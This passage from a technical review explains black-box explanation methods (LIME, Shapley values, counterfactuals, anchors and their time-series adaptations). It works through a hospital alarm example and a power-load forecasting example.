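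For a model of wine data, however, the sign of one coefficient flipped as the width changed, so the same input could seem to raise the prediction or lower it. The number of bins can also reduce an input's coefficient to zero, however strongly the model uses that input. For a linear model, LIME multiplies the true coefficient by the average difference between the typical value in the patient's bin and the typical values in the other bins. If an input is spread evenly from −10 to 10, five bins have typical values of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, so for a patient in the middle bin the differences cancel and the coefficient is zero. With four bins and a patient in the third, the multiplier is about 3.3. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this kind of test on a linear model with ten inputs, and going from four bins to five took all ten coefficients close to zero.

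They recommend a wide kernel because it avoids the region where coefficients vanish or behave erratically, and they find the default satisfactory. But the default is so wide that, by their formulas, an altered record still has about half the weight of the original when every input has moved to another bin. At that setting, LIME's explanations are less local than its name suggests.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies random sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME, since two runs on the same patient can produce different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. A user can therefore reduce the noise with more queries, but this does not remove the effects of the width or the bins.

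### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. In explanations, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which someone could reveal the inputs:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

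The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i. There are n inputs in total, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when i is added to S.

The simplified alarm has two inputs and so only two orders:

| Order | Effect of heart rate | Effect of blood pressure |
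|---|---|---|
| Heart rate first | 0.1 → 0.3, or +0.2 | 0.3 → 0.8, or +0.5 |
| Blood pressure first | 0.2 → 0.8, or +0.6 | 0.1 → 0.2, or +0.1 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.3 |

The two averages add up to 0.7, the rise from 0.1 to 0.8. They match the wide-kernel LIME result here, but with more than two inputs the methods usually give different results.

The score in this example follows the formula 0.1 + 0.2h + 0.1b + 0.4hb, where h is 1 if the heart rate is known to be high and b is 1 if the blood pressure is known to be low. The last term is an interaction that adds 0.4 only when the patient has both signs. The Shapley calculation gives half of it to each input, so heart rate gets 0.2 + 0.2 and blood pressure gets 0.1 + 0.2.

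This split hides the interaction. A second alarm could output 0.5 with only high heart rate and 0.4 with only low blood pressure, but otherwise match the first. Its two effects add up without interacting, yet its Shapley values are also 0.4 and 0.3. If the patient's heart rate returned to normal, the second alarm's score would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, while the first's would fall to 0.2. Reading "0.4 for heart rate" as the amount the score would drop is therefore correct for the second alarm but not for the first, whose score would drop by 0.6.

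Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the main theoretical case for Shapley values in machine learning, under the name SHAP. They consider explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up. They want these explanations to have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers plus a starting value equal the model's output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent gets zero.
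- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number doesn't fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties, which is a good reason to use them if you have already decided to give each input a single number. It doesn't follow that a single number is enough, and for the two alarms above it isn't.

Lundberg and Lee also found a way to get Shapley values from the kind of regression LIME uses. Their method, KernelSHAP, changes the weights. A record in which k of the n inputs are switched on gets the weight

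(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. With ten channels, a record with one channel on has a weight of 0.1, and so does a record with nine on. A record with five on has a weight of about 0.0014, or one seventieth as much. So these weights don't measure closeness to the patient at all, since a record with nearly everything removed counts as much as one with nearly everything intact.

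The weighting formula gives infinite weight to the records with no inputs or all inputs on. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, KernelSHAP turns these two into hard constraints that the linear formula must match exactly. For the simplified alarm, the two attributions must add up to 0.7. The regression gives the pair closest to the separate effects of 0.2 and 0.1, which is 0.4 and 0.3, an increase of 0.2 in each.

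### What it means to remove an input

Because most models can't run with an input missing, every v(S) depends on the choice of replacement values. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, list three common choices:

- A baseline puts one fixed value in each gap, such as a normal blood pressure.
- The interventional (or marginal) choice fills the gaps with values from other patients, whatever the known inputs are, and averages the outputs.
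- The conditional choice also averages, but only over values that go with the known inputs. If the heart rate is 130, it fills in the blood pressures of patients with a heart rate of 130.

The last two can give very different explanations when inputs are related. Suppose a patient's record contains the heart rate from a chest monitor and the pulse from a finger clip, and the two always agree. The model uses only the heart rate. Its average score is 0.1, and this patient's score is 0.5. Under the interventional choice, knowing the pulse alone leaves the expected score at 0.1, so heart rate gets credit for the whole 0.4 difference and pulse gets none. Under the conditional choice, knowing either input is enough to determine the heart rate and bring the expected score to 0.5, so each gets 0.2, even though the model doesn't use the pulse.

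In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue on causal grounds that the interventional choice is the right way to drop an input. Critics can object that this choice creates unrealistic records, such as one that combines a patient's heart rate of 130 with another patient's pulse of 70.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the use, which seems correct. The 0.2 for pulse would mislead an engineer who wants to know which channels the alarm uses, but it might satisfy a doctor who wants to know which measurements carry information about the risk.

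Users often don't know which choice their software uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional choice but approximate them by assuming independent inputs, which amounts to using the interventional one. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) describes the popular package shap as estimating mainly interventional values and the package shapr as estimating conditional ones. Two hospitals could therefore report different "Shapley values" for the same patient and the same alarm without either having made a mistake.

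### Counterfactuals and anchors

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. The task is to find the smallest change v that alters the decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

where c(x) is the model's decision for the input x and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. In the earlier example of bed 12, v is the 15-point rise in blood pressure.

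The size of a change depends on the units. A rise of 1 in potassium is serious for a patient and a rise of 1 in blood pressure is negligible, but they count the same unless someone rescales the channels first. Several different changes may also be equally small. One nurse could read that the blood pressure would have to be higher and another that the heart rate would have to be lower, and both explanations would be correct.

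Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest inputs to the original that get a different decision, from weak ones, which are any inputs that get a different decision. Practical programs search by rules of thumb and don't guarantee the closest point. A weak counterfactual is very easy to find, since the record of any patient who didn't trigger the alarm is one, but that record may differ from bed 12's in all 480 readings.

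Anchors work in the opposite direction, by describing what could change without affecting the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced them in 2018 as a successor to LIME. An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if the latest heart rate is above 120 and the latest blood pressure is below 90, the alarm sounds". Two numbers describe how good a rule is:

- Precision is the probability that the model gives the same decision as for the original input when the rule holds.
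- Coverage is the probability that the rule holds for a randomly chosen input.

If 30 in 1,000 records satisfy the rule and 29 of those set off the alarm, the rule's coverage is 3% and its precision is about 97%. Raising precision tends to lower coverage. For example, a rule that listed all 480 of a patient's readings would have perfect precision and almost no coverage.

*MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the goal as finding the rule with the widest coverage among those that hold for this input and very probably reach a set precision. *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports that the default software instead looks for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 95%, because coverage can take a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more. An earlier version of the method, described in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), builds the rule one condition at a time, adding whichever condition raises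 precision most. It estimates precision by sampling altered inputs and running the model on them.

The 95% threshold causes a problem when the event is rare. If only 3% of the sampled records set off the alarm, predicting "no alarm" without any conditions is right 97% of the time, which already meets the threshold. The shortest acceptable rule for a patient without an alarm is therefore empty and explains nothing. Anchors are more useful for patients who do set off the alarm.

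### Methods for the whole model

The methods described so far explain one prediction. Permutation importance is a global method that measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. For the alarm, an engineer takes the records of 1,000 past patients whose outcomes are known and measures the alarm's error. The engineer then shuffles the blood pressures between patients, so that each record has another patient's, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the importance of blood pressure.

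Shuffling is a form of interventional replacement, so it creates the same unrealistic records. It can also understate the importance of related inputs. If the alarm uses both the heart rate and the pulse, shuffling either one leaves the other intact, so the error may rise only a little each time.

A partial dependence plot shows the direction of an effect as well as its size. The engineer sets every patient's potassium to 3.0, averages the 1,000 scores, does the same for 3.2, 3.4 and so on, and plots the averages. The curve could show that the risk is high at both ends and low in the middle, which a single importance score can't. But an average can hide opposite effects. If raising an input adds 0.2 to the score for half the patients and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the curve is flat, and the input looks irrelevant even though it affects every patient's score.

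### Integrated gradients as a contrast

Integrated gradients is a widely used attribution method, but it is not model-agnostic because it needs the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. It moves in a straight line from a baseline record x′ to the real record x and adds up the gradients along the line. The attribution of input i is (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα. Suppose the formula for the simplified alarm also holds for values of h and b between 0 and 1. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for heart rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and averages 0.4, while the gradient for blood pressure rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and averages 0.3. These averages are the attributions, and here they equal the Shapley values, though for most models the two methods differ. Neural network software computes the gradients for all inputs together,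 so 50 steps along the line take 50 gradient calculations whether there are two inputs or 480. A hospital that can only send queries to a vendor's model can't use this method, and a random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps.

### How many queries each method needs

Without gradients, a method can get information about the model only by running it repeatedly. The table shows how this applies to the alarm, assuming one fixed replacement value for each input and, for the global methods, 1,000 past patients.

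| Method | What sets the number of queries | Queries for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | The user; Ribeiro and colleagues use 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, ten channels | 2 to the power of the number of inputs | 1,024 |
| Exact Shapley values, 480 readings | The same | About 3 × 10^144 |
| Estimated Shapley values, 480 readings | Often about 100 per input in tests | 48,000 |
| Counterfactual | The search program | 960 to try each reading once up and once down |
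| Anchor | How close the competing conditions are | 48,000 to test one condition per reading on 100 samples each |
| Permutation importance, ten channels | Patients × (1 + channels × shuffles) | 51,000 with five shuffles |
| Partial dependence, one channel | Patients × values tried | 20,000 with 20 values |

If a model takes a tenth of a second per query and runs queries one at a time, LIME would take about eight minutes and estimating the Shapley values about 80. With the interventional choice, if replacements are drawn from 100 other patients, each v(S) takes 100 queries, so the total rises from 48,000 queries to 4.8 million. The global methods also take a lot of computation, but an engineer runs them only once per model rather than for every alarm.

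Treating each whole channel as a single input reduces the exact calculation to 1,024 queries. Grouping inputs this way takes far less computation than the other remedies, and many versions for time series depend on it, but the explanation can't show which hours mattered.

### Estimating Shapley values for large inputs

The simplest estimator reveals the inputs one by one in a random order and records each change in the output. With 480 readings, one pass takes 481 queries and yields one rough estimate per input. KernelSHAP does better because it uses every query to estimate all the attributions.

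Paired sampling improves the estimates further. Whenever the program tries a group of inputs, it also tries the opposite group, which contains the inputs the first left out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs for opposite groups.

This is easy to check with the simplified alarm, which has two pairs of opposite groups. The outputs for everything and nothing differ by 0.7, and those for heart rate alone and blood pressure alone differ by 0.1. Heart rate gets (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4, and blood pressure gets (0.7 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. The additive alarm with outputs of 0.5 and 0.4 has the same two differences, so its Shapley values are the same. An estimator can safely ignore the information that would have revealed the interaction.

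Fumagalli and colleagues use this result in an estimator called OddSHAP. It first fits a set of decision trees to the sampled outputs to find which interactions matter, then runs a regression with only the terms that can affect Shapley values. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks, at about 100 queries per input. On the largest task, with 101 inputs and 11,126 queries, the average squared error was 0.13 for OddSHAP, 0.75 for LeverageSHAP (an improved KernelSHAP) and 2.7 for sampling random orders. OddSHAP had the best average rank, but other estimators did better on some of the smaller tasks.

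All of these programs fix their sampling scheme before collecting any outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier outputs to choose the next query. It maintains a statistical model that predicts the output from which inputs are present and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then queries the pair of opposite groups that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. In tests on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 inputs and up to 8,192 queries, it had the lowest overall error at every query limit, and it sometimes needed only about half as many queries as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

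The method needs computing time between queries, which came to about a quarter of an hour for the larger tasks at 8,192 queries, so it is worth using only for slow models. It reached the same accuracy sooner than OddSHAP when a query took at least a tenth of a second, but OddSHAP was faster when a query took a hundredth of a second. Rundel and colleagues also ran the method on a task with 1,024 inputs, where an approximation cut one stage of the calculation from 12 minutes to 14 seconds. They say that very large inputs and query budgets still take a lot of computation, and that it is an open question whether the accuracy advantage lasts at that size.

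### Finding interactions in large inputs

Better estimates of Shapley values still give one number per input. Some researchers have tried to report interactions between inputs, which is difficult because so many are possible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can find combinations such as "never fails", which word-by-word scores miss.

SPEX assumes that very few of the possible interactions matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Each important interaction makes the output rise and fall in its own pattern across the masked versions, and a decoder uses that pattern to identify the words involved. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so SPEX can handle inputs of about 1,000 words, while earlier interaction methods could handle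 only about 20.

SPEX still needs around 20,000 queries for 100 inputs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Butler and colleagues noticed that important interactions in language models tend to be nested, meaning that if a group of three words matters, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees fitted one after another are good at picking up nested patterns, so ProxySPEX trains such trees on the outputs for randomly masked inputs and extracts the interactions from them. On two tasks it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. For an input the size of the alarm's, the budgets they tested would come to between 8,600 and 34,200 queries.

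Both teams judged their explanations mainly by how well they predicted the model's output on new, randomly masked inputs. ProxySPEX did roughly 15% to 25% better on this test than a linear formula with one term per input. SHAP values did worse than guessing the average output every time, but the test favours methods designed to predict the output on such inputs, and Shapley values have a different purpose. Text with half its words masked is also an unusual input for a language model, so a good result on it doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the model's output on ordinary text.

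Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX with human judgement on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. The interactions SPEX found overlapped with the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that this comparison can't confirm that SPEX's combinations are right, because the human annotations are only a flat list. In any case, agreement with people indicates plausibility more than faithfulness.

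The main tests in both papers used language models and models that combine text with images. The methods rely on a model having few, nested interactions. An alarm that reacts to many small changes over 48 hours might not have this structure, and someone would have to check that before using the methods on a ward.

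## How the methods are adapted to time series

In their standard form, LIME and SHAP would give each of the hospital alarm's 480 readings its own score. These scores would be of little use, because the methods ignore several properties of a time series. A single reading means little without its neighbours. Neighbouring readings also depend on each other, so changing one alone produces a record that no patient would have. An event may affect the model's output only hours later. The important feature may be a shape, a slow trend or a rhythm, which no single reading contains. A forecasting model's output is also itself a series, so it isn't obvious what the scores should refer to.

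Researchers have adapted the methods to deal with each of these problems, and they usually present the adapted versions as suitable for black boxes. Some of these need only the model's outputs, but others need its gradients or internal states, which a hospital that pays to query a vendor's model can't get.

### Grouping readings into segments

The simplest remedy is to score segments instead of single readings. Cutting each of the alarm's ten channels into four 12-hour segments reduces the number of inputs from 480 to 40. At about 100 queries per input, estimating the Shapley values then takes about 4,000 queries instead of 48,000, though calculating them exactly would still take about a trillion.

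The position of a cut can change the explanation. Suppose that blood pressure falls between hour 34 and hour 39, and that this adds 0.45 to the alarm's score only if the whole fall is present. A cut after hour 36 splits the fall between two segments. Replacing either segment removes the whole 0.45, so the Shapley calculation gives each 0.225. A heart rate segment with a Shapley value of 0.30 then ranks first, although the fall in blood pressure adds more to the alarm's score. If all the cuts came three hours earlier, one segment would contain the whole fall, get the 0.45 and rank first.

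Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, point out that fixed windows can split an important pattern, or be much longer or shorter than it. Their method is LIME with segments as the parts, so it needs only the model's outputs. They offer six ways to cut a series:

- Uniform cuts make all segments the same length.
- Exponential cuts make segments longer towards the end. For 48 hours, they would come to roughly 1, 3, 7 and 37 hours. This seems a poor choice for the alarm, since nearly everything recent would share one score.
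- SAX cuts divide the range of values into bands and start a new segment whenever the series enters another band. A heart rate that goes from normal to high and back gives three segments. The program adds bands until it has about as many segments as the user wants.
- The other three use the matrix profile, which records how much each stretch of the series differs from the most similar stretch elsewhere in it. One of them cuts where this difference changes abruptly. The other two group stretches with similar differences, and they disagree only about readings that belong to two overlapping stretches.

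Schlegel and colleagues call their results preliminary. Splitting the series into equal segments worked well on windows of 24 time steps, while splitting it at abrupt changes worked better on windows of 72, so a user can't safely pick one rule for all data.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes several other methods that use segments or time steps as the units of a Shapley calculation. TimeSHAP treats each time step, with all its channels, as one unit, so the alarm would have 48 units. WindowSHAP uses fixed windows. TSHAP slides a window along the series, which should make the result depend less on any one way of cutting the series. All three estimate their scores from the model's outputs.

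Kim and Park object that these methods pay too little attention to how channels change together. If blood pressure falls while heart rate climbs, a doctor sees one event, but the explanation may divide it between two channels or among many hours. Their own method builds units that cover several channels:

1. It measures how strongly each pair of channels depends on each other in the training data, including non-linear relationships, and groups the channels that depend on each other most. In data from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, it paired the neighbouring chest leads V2 and V3, and also V4 and V5.
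2. For the record it is explaining, it tries each possible cut in each group and compares the values before and after. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it keeps the cut and searches each part for further cuts.
3. It treats each group's segments as units and estimates their Shapley values, putting each channel's average in place of the readings it removes.

On electricity transformer data with seven variables and 128 time steps, this reduced 896 inputs to about 24 units. The method needs training data as well as the model's outputs, but a hospital could probably use its own patients' records.

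It isn't clear that cutting a time series at natural breaks helps by itself. Kim and Park compared versions of their method with a deletion test, which replaces the inputs an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the result changes. With grouped channels, cuts at natural breaks scored 25.86 and the same number of evenly spaced cuts scored 23.25 (higher is better). With separate channels, the natural breaks did worse, at 18.15 against 20.79. The effect of cutting at natural breaks therefore depends on how the channels are grouped.

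The groups also stay the same for every patient, although relationships between channels can change during an illness. Kim and Park tried regrouping the channels within each segment of artificial data where the relationships changed partway through. Regrouping found the true patterns slightly more accurately but took 1.7 times as long.

### Replacing values without breaking the series

Larger units make the choice of replacement values more important, because a bad choice affects 12 hours rather than one. Suppose blood pressure is 120 until hour 24, falls steadily to 80 by hour 37 and then stays there. A method tests whether the fall mattered by replacing hours 25 to 36.

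| Replacement | Blood pressure at hours 25 to 36 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 throughout | The record looks like a cardiac arrest or a loose sensor |
| Average across patients | 115 throughout | Pressure now drops from 115 to 80 in a single hour |
| Straight line between the neighbours | A steady fall from 120 to 80 | The line reproduces the fall |
| Local blurring | Almost the same as before | Only quick changes disappear |
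| Values from a learned generator | Around 120, with normal variation | Pressure still drops suddenly at hour 37 if the generator uses only earlier readings |

If the developers have rescaled each channel so that its average is zero, the first two rows describe the same replacement, and zero is less extreme than it looks. On the transformer data, replacing the average with zeros or random noise lowered Kim and Park's deletion score by only 4% to 5%. But a flat line or a sudden drop may affect a model much more if it has learned to recognise a collapsing patient.

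*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) uses the straight line because it avoids sudden jumps. The line removes a spike well but leaves a steady trend unchanged, so a trend could appear to have no effect simply because the method never removed it.

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar published in 2021, uses blurring. It gives every reading a mask value between 0 and 1, leaving the reading unchanged at 1 and replacing it below 1 with a weighted average of neighbouring readings. Lower mask values give more weight to distant neighbours. The program adjusts all 480 mask values to leave as few readings as possible sharp while keeping the model's output close to the original, and the readings that stay sharp are the explanation. Like the straight line, blurring can't remove a constant level. If a patient's blood pressure has been 80 for two days, the average of the neighbouring readings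 is also 80.

Dynamask is an example of a method for "black boxes" that needs more than queries, because it adjusts the mask by following the model's gradients. The vendor's engineers could use it on the alarm, but the hospital couldn't. It also wouldn't work on a random forest, which has no gradients.

FIT (Tonekaboni et al., 2020) takes its replacement values from a generator, a second model that learns from past records which values are likely to come next. FIT runs the black box on the record up to the current hour, so no later readings can conflict with the replacements. It needs only the black box's outputs and a collection of records for training the generator.

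The replacements are realistic, but they have the drawback of the conditional choice described earlier. If a patient's heart rate was 120 at noon, the generator will probably draw a value near 120 for one o'clock. The alarm's score then hardly changes, even if the alarm depends heavily on heart rate. FIT therefore assigns importance to what is new in a reading, which may suit a nurse who wants to know what has just changed.

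### Delayed effects

FIT compares predictions at the hour when a reading arrives, so it can miss a reading whose effect comes later. For example, a low potassium result at hour 40 might barely change the alarm's score until the heart rate becomes irregular at hour 43. Kim and Park cite earlier warnings that ordinary explanation methods tend to give too much credit to the current input and too little to past events.

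WinIT (Leung et al., 2023) measures a reading's importance by its effect on a window of later predictions. To find how the potassium reading at hour 40 affected the score at hour 43, it replaces the potassium readings from hour 40 to hour 43 with values from a generator and records how much the score changes. It then does the same for hours 41 to 43 only. If the first replacement changes the score by 0.25 and the second by 0.05, WinIT assigns the reading at hour 40 the difference, 0.20. It repeats this for the other predictions in the window and combines the results.

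Replacing only the reading at hour 40 might not change the score at all, because potassium changes slowly and the readings at hours 41 to 43 would still indicate roughly what it had been. Autocorrelation causes this problem for many methods, and researchers have proved that it makes some of them assign importance incorrectly.

Like FIT, WinIT needs only the model's outputs and records for training a generator. It takes many more queries than FIT because it tests each reading against several later predictions. The user also has to choose the length of the window, and a 10-hour window misses an effect that takes 12 hours to appear.

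### Rhythm, context and learned patterns

A segment's score shows where something important happened but not what it was. The prediction may have depended on the blood pressure's level, slope or fluctuations.

Frequency-based methods can test whether a rhythm mattered. A Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, and these methods remove waves instead of hours. A channel with 48 hourly readings consists of an average and 24 waves, the longest lasting 48 hours and the shortest two. If removing the 24-hour wave from the temperature channel lowered the alarm's score from 0.86 to 0.60, the alarm would depend on the patient's day-and-night rhythm, which no single reading could show.

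FreqRISE, which Brüsch and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes random sets of the waves that make up a series, turns each result back into an ordinary series and runs the model on it. A wave gets a high score if the model's confidence in its original answer tends to stay high when that wave is present. The method needs only the model's outputs. The scores don't show when something happened, because each wave runs through the whole record. Sharp spikes are also hard to handle because it takes many waves to describe one.

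A pattern's meaning can depend on the rest of the series too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a heartbeat spike, which may mean something different during exercise than at rest. For CoLaX, they train a companion network on labelled series. One part learns a set of short, typical patterns, and another learns to summarise the whole series. The summary determines how much weight each pattern gets in that series. Each stretch where the weighted match is strong enough becomes a segment, and a Shapley calculation scores the segments using only the black box's outputs.

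The weak point of CoLaX is that the companion network chooses which segments to change. CoLaX leaves the rest of the series unchanged in every query, so it can't measure whether anything there affects the prediction. If a zero reading from a loose sensor set off the alarm, but the companion network hadn't learned that pattern, that reading would get a score of 0. The final map also drops the signs of the Shapley values, so it doesn't show whether a segment made the prediction more or less likely.

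*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaces segments with learned concepts. Like Mishra's work on Chronos, it uses a sparse autoencoder, but one trained on the series themselves rather than on the model's internal activity. The autoencoder's features are the concepts, and a decoder rebuilds the series from the few that are active. At the sizes that worked best in the paper's tests, the alarm would have about 720 to 816 concepts, which is more than its number of readings, though most would be inactive for any one patient.

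During training, the method also tries to rebuild each series so that the black box gives it the same output as the original. To test a concept, the program switches it off, decodes the remaining ones and runs the black box on the result. The decoder always produces a complete series, so there is no gap to fill. For example, if a concept represented falling blood pressure with rising heart rate, the new series would show the same patient without that combination, provided the decoder had learned enough about real patients. Oublal and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs large, representative datasets.

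The concepts have no names at first. To name one, someone has to collect examples with and without a known pattern, such as the onset of tachycardia, and train a classifier to distinguish the two groups by which concepts are active. Naming concepts therefore also requires the labelling work that De Felice and colleagues discussed for interpretable models, although a user could limit it to the most important concepts.

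Oublal and colleagues prove that the method ranks the effects of two concepts correctly as long as its errors are smaller than half the difference between the true effects. The condition is sensible, but a user who doesn't know the true effects can't check it. After training, the method is also faster than Dynamask, taking 4 to 5 milliseconds per explanation in their measurements, compared with 150 to 800.

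Oublal and colleagues also say that TimeSAE needs only queries. This is doubtful, because their procedure for finding counterfactuals uses the gradient of the black box's output with respect to the concepts. Training the autoencoder to preserve that output would normally require gradients too. Someone without access to the gradients could estimate them from extra queries, but this would be slow with hundreds of concepts. The hospital may therefore be unable to run TimeSAE on the vendor's alarm.

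### Counterfactuals for time series

The counterfactual for bed 12 was the same record with blood pressure 15 points higher since hour 42. A program that looks only for the smallest change might instead raise the pressure at hour 47 alone, though no patient's blood pressure jumps for an hour and then returns to exactly where it was.

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys methods for finding counterfactuals for time series classifiers and discusses what makes the results implausible. The most obvious fault is a sudden jump, but a changed series may also contain impossible values or lose the autocorrelation or rhythms of real data. If one event normally leads to another, changing the first without the second gives a history that couldn't have happened. Channels also have to be consistent with each other. For example, a patient who is no longer bleeding would usually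 have both a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure.

Distance from the original is a poor guide to whether a person can interpret the change. Two altered series can be equally far from the original even if one has a single shifted segment and the other has slight noise in every reading. Schlegel and Seidl found that evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could change more than 70% of the time points by tiny amounts. A nurse could consider what one altered segment means, but would probably learn nothing from hundreds of tiny changes, even if their total size was smaller.

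The survey sorts the methods into six families.

| Family | How it finds a changed series | What it needs besides outputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Adjusts the readings until the decision changes, with a penalty for distance | Usually gradients, though some versions estimate them from outputs | Spreads small changes across the series |
| Evolutionary | Mutates and recombines many candidates and keeps the best | Nothing | Takes minutes to hours for each explanation |
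| Instance-based | Borrows segments from a real series that got the other decision | Example series, and in some versions gradients or the model's attention weights | Fails if no similar example exists |
| Latent-space | Compresses the series into a few numbers, changes those and decodes the result | Training data, and often gradients | The changed numbers may have no clear meaning |
| Segment-based | Changes a typical or unusual segment | Usually training data | Misses decisions that depend on the overall trend |
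| Hybrid | Combines several of these approaches | Depends on the combination | Has many settings to choose |

Native Guide, an instance-based method, uses real data to keep its altered records realistic. For bed 12, it would find the most similar patient whose record did not set off the alarm. It would then use an attribution method to find the segment of bed 12's record that mattered most, and replace it with the same hours from the other patient's record. If the score was still above 0.8, it could replace a longer segment. Native Guide works through queries alone only if the attribution method does, so one that needs the model's gradients could not be used on the vendor's alarm.

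The borrowed segment is realistic by itself, but it may not join smoothly to the hours on either side or match the other channels. CoMTE, which Schlegel and Seidl class as an optimisation method, avoids breaks in time by looking for a small set of whole channels to change. An explanation might be that the alarm would have stayed silent with a different blood pressure channel. This is easy to understand but doesn't show which hours mattered. According to the survey, few methods explicitly preserve long trends or seasonal patterns, and most don't guarantee that the channels fit together.

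Different methods can also give different explanations for the same series. Schlegel and Seidl illustrate this with a recording from a car sensor. An optimisation method could shift the whole series slightly downwards, while Native Guide might replace one wavy segment around time step 100. An evolutionary method could offer several alternatives, such as one change near step 100 and another in a dip near step 250. Showing several alternatives seems more honest than showing one, but someone who has just heard an alarm may not have time to compare them.

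A counterfactual for a patient is also easy to mistake for medical advice. It describes what the model would predict from a different record. Raising the patient's blood pressure with a drug might not make the patient safer, because the drug would affect other channels, and the model may have learned that low pressure goes with an illness that the drug doesn't treat. And the readings from hour 42 are already in the past. Schlegel and Seidl say that current methods rarely consider which changes are possible.

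Another problem is that the smallest change usually leaves the score just below the threshold. If the counterfactual for bed 12 had a score of 0.79, a little noise in one reading could set off the alarm again. Asking for a score of 0.7 or lower would give a more reliable statement about the model, but the change would have to be larger.

### Explaining a forecast

Most attribution methods assume that a model returns one number, as the alarm does. A model that forecasts the load on a power grid for the next 24 hours returns 24 numbers. Scoring each of the past 48 hours against each forecast hour would give 1,152 scores for a single channel, which is too many to read.

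A common solution is to summarise the forecast first. ShapTime, as described in *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025), calculates Shapley values for segments of the input and measures their effect on the average of the forecast. An average can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose that yesterday's evening peak raises the forecast for the morning by 100 megawatts and lowers the forecast for the evening by the same amount. The average stays the same, so the peak appears irrelevant, even though a grid operator needs to know about both changes. Kreuzer and colleagues object to TS-MULE for a similar reason, because its scores relate to the accuracy of the whole forecast.

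PAX-TS is designed around questions that users ask, such as why the forecast for 15:00 is so low or how to increase the forecast's trend. It makes a small change to the input, reruns the model and measures how the property in question changes. This requires only the model's outputs.

To avoid an isolated spike, PAX-TS also changes the neighbouring readings. When it changes the reading at time t, each reading x_i within a set distance becomes

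x_i + α · w_p · w_a · x_i

Here α is the size of the change, such as 0.05 for an increase of 5%. The weight w_p = exp(−s((i − t)/w)²) falls as i moves away from t, where w is the width of the affected window and s controls how quickly the effect fades. The weight w_a is the smaller of x_i and x_t divided by the larger, so readings with values very different from x_t change less.

Suppose the load was 1,000 megawatts at 18:00, 900 at 17:00 and 800 at 16:00. With an increase of 5%, a width of two hours and s = 1, the load rises by 50 megawatts at 18:00, about 32 at 17:00 and about 12 at 16:00. Earlier hours stay the same. The peak is slightly higher but has roughly the same shape, which a real grid could easily produce.

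PAX-TS then calculates a change ratio:

r = (new value of the property − old value) / size of the change to the input

If the input changes by 60 units in total and the forecast's peak rises by 15 megawatts, the ratio is 0.25. The program repeats this for several values of α, reverses the sign for decreases and averages the results. Kreuzer and colleagues say four or fewer values are enough in practice. Testing each of 48 past hours with four values takes 193 queries, including one for the original forecast.

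The method can also change a property of the whole input, such as its average, its variance or the slope of its trend. A small table then shows how each property of the input affects each property of the forecast. A user could act on this table more easily than on a thousand separate scores. In an example with the forecasting model iTransformer, raising the lowest point of the input reduced the highest point of the forecast. Raising the input's average, variance or trend increased the forecast's highest point more than raising the input's highest point did.

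For data with several channels, PAX-TS changes each channel at each time step and averages the size of the effects on the forecast. The averages show which channels the model uses, but not whether the effects were positive or negative. Because the method makes only one change at a time, it can also miss interactions.

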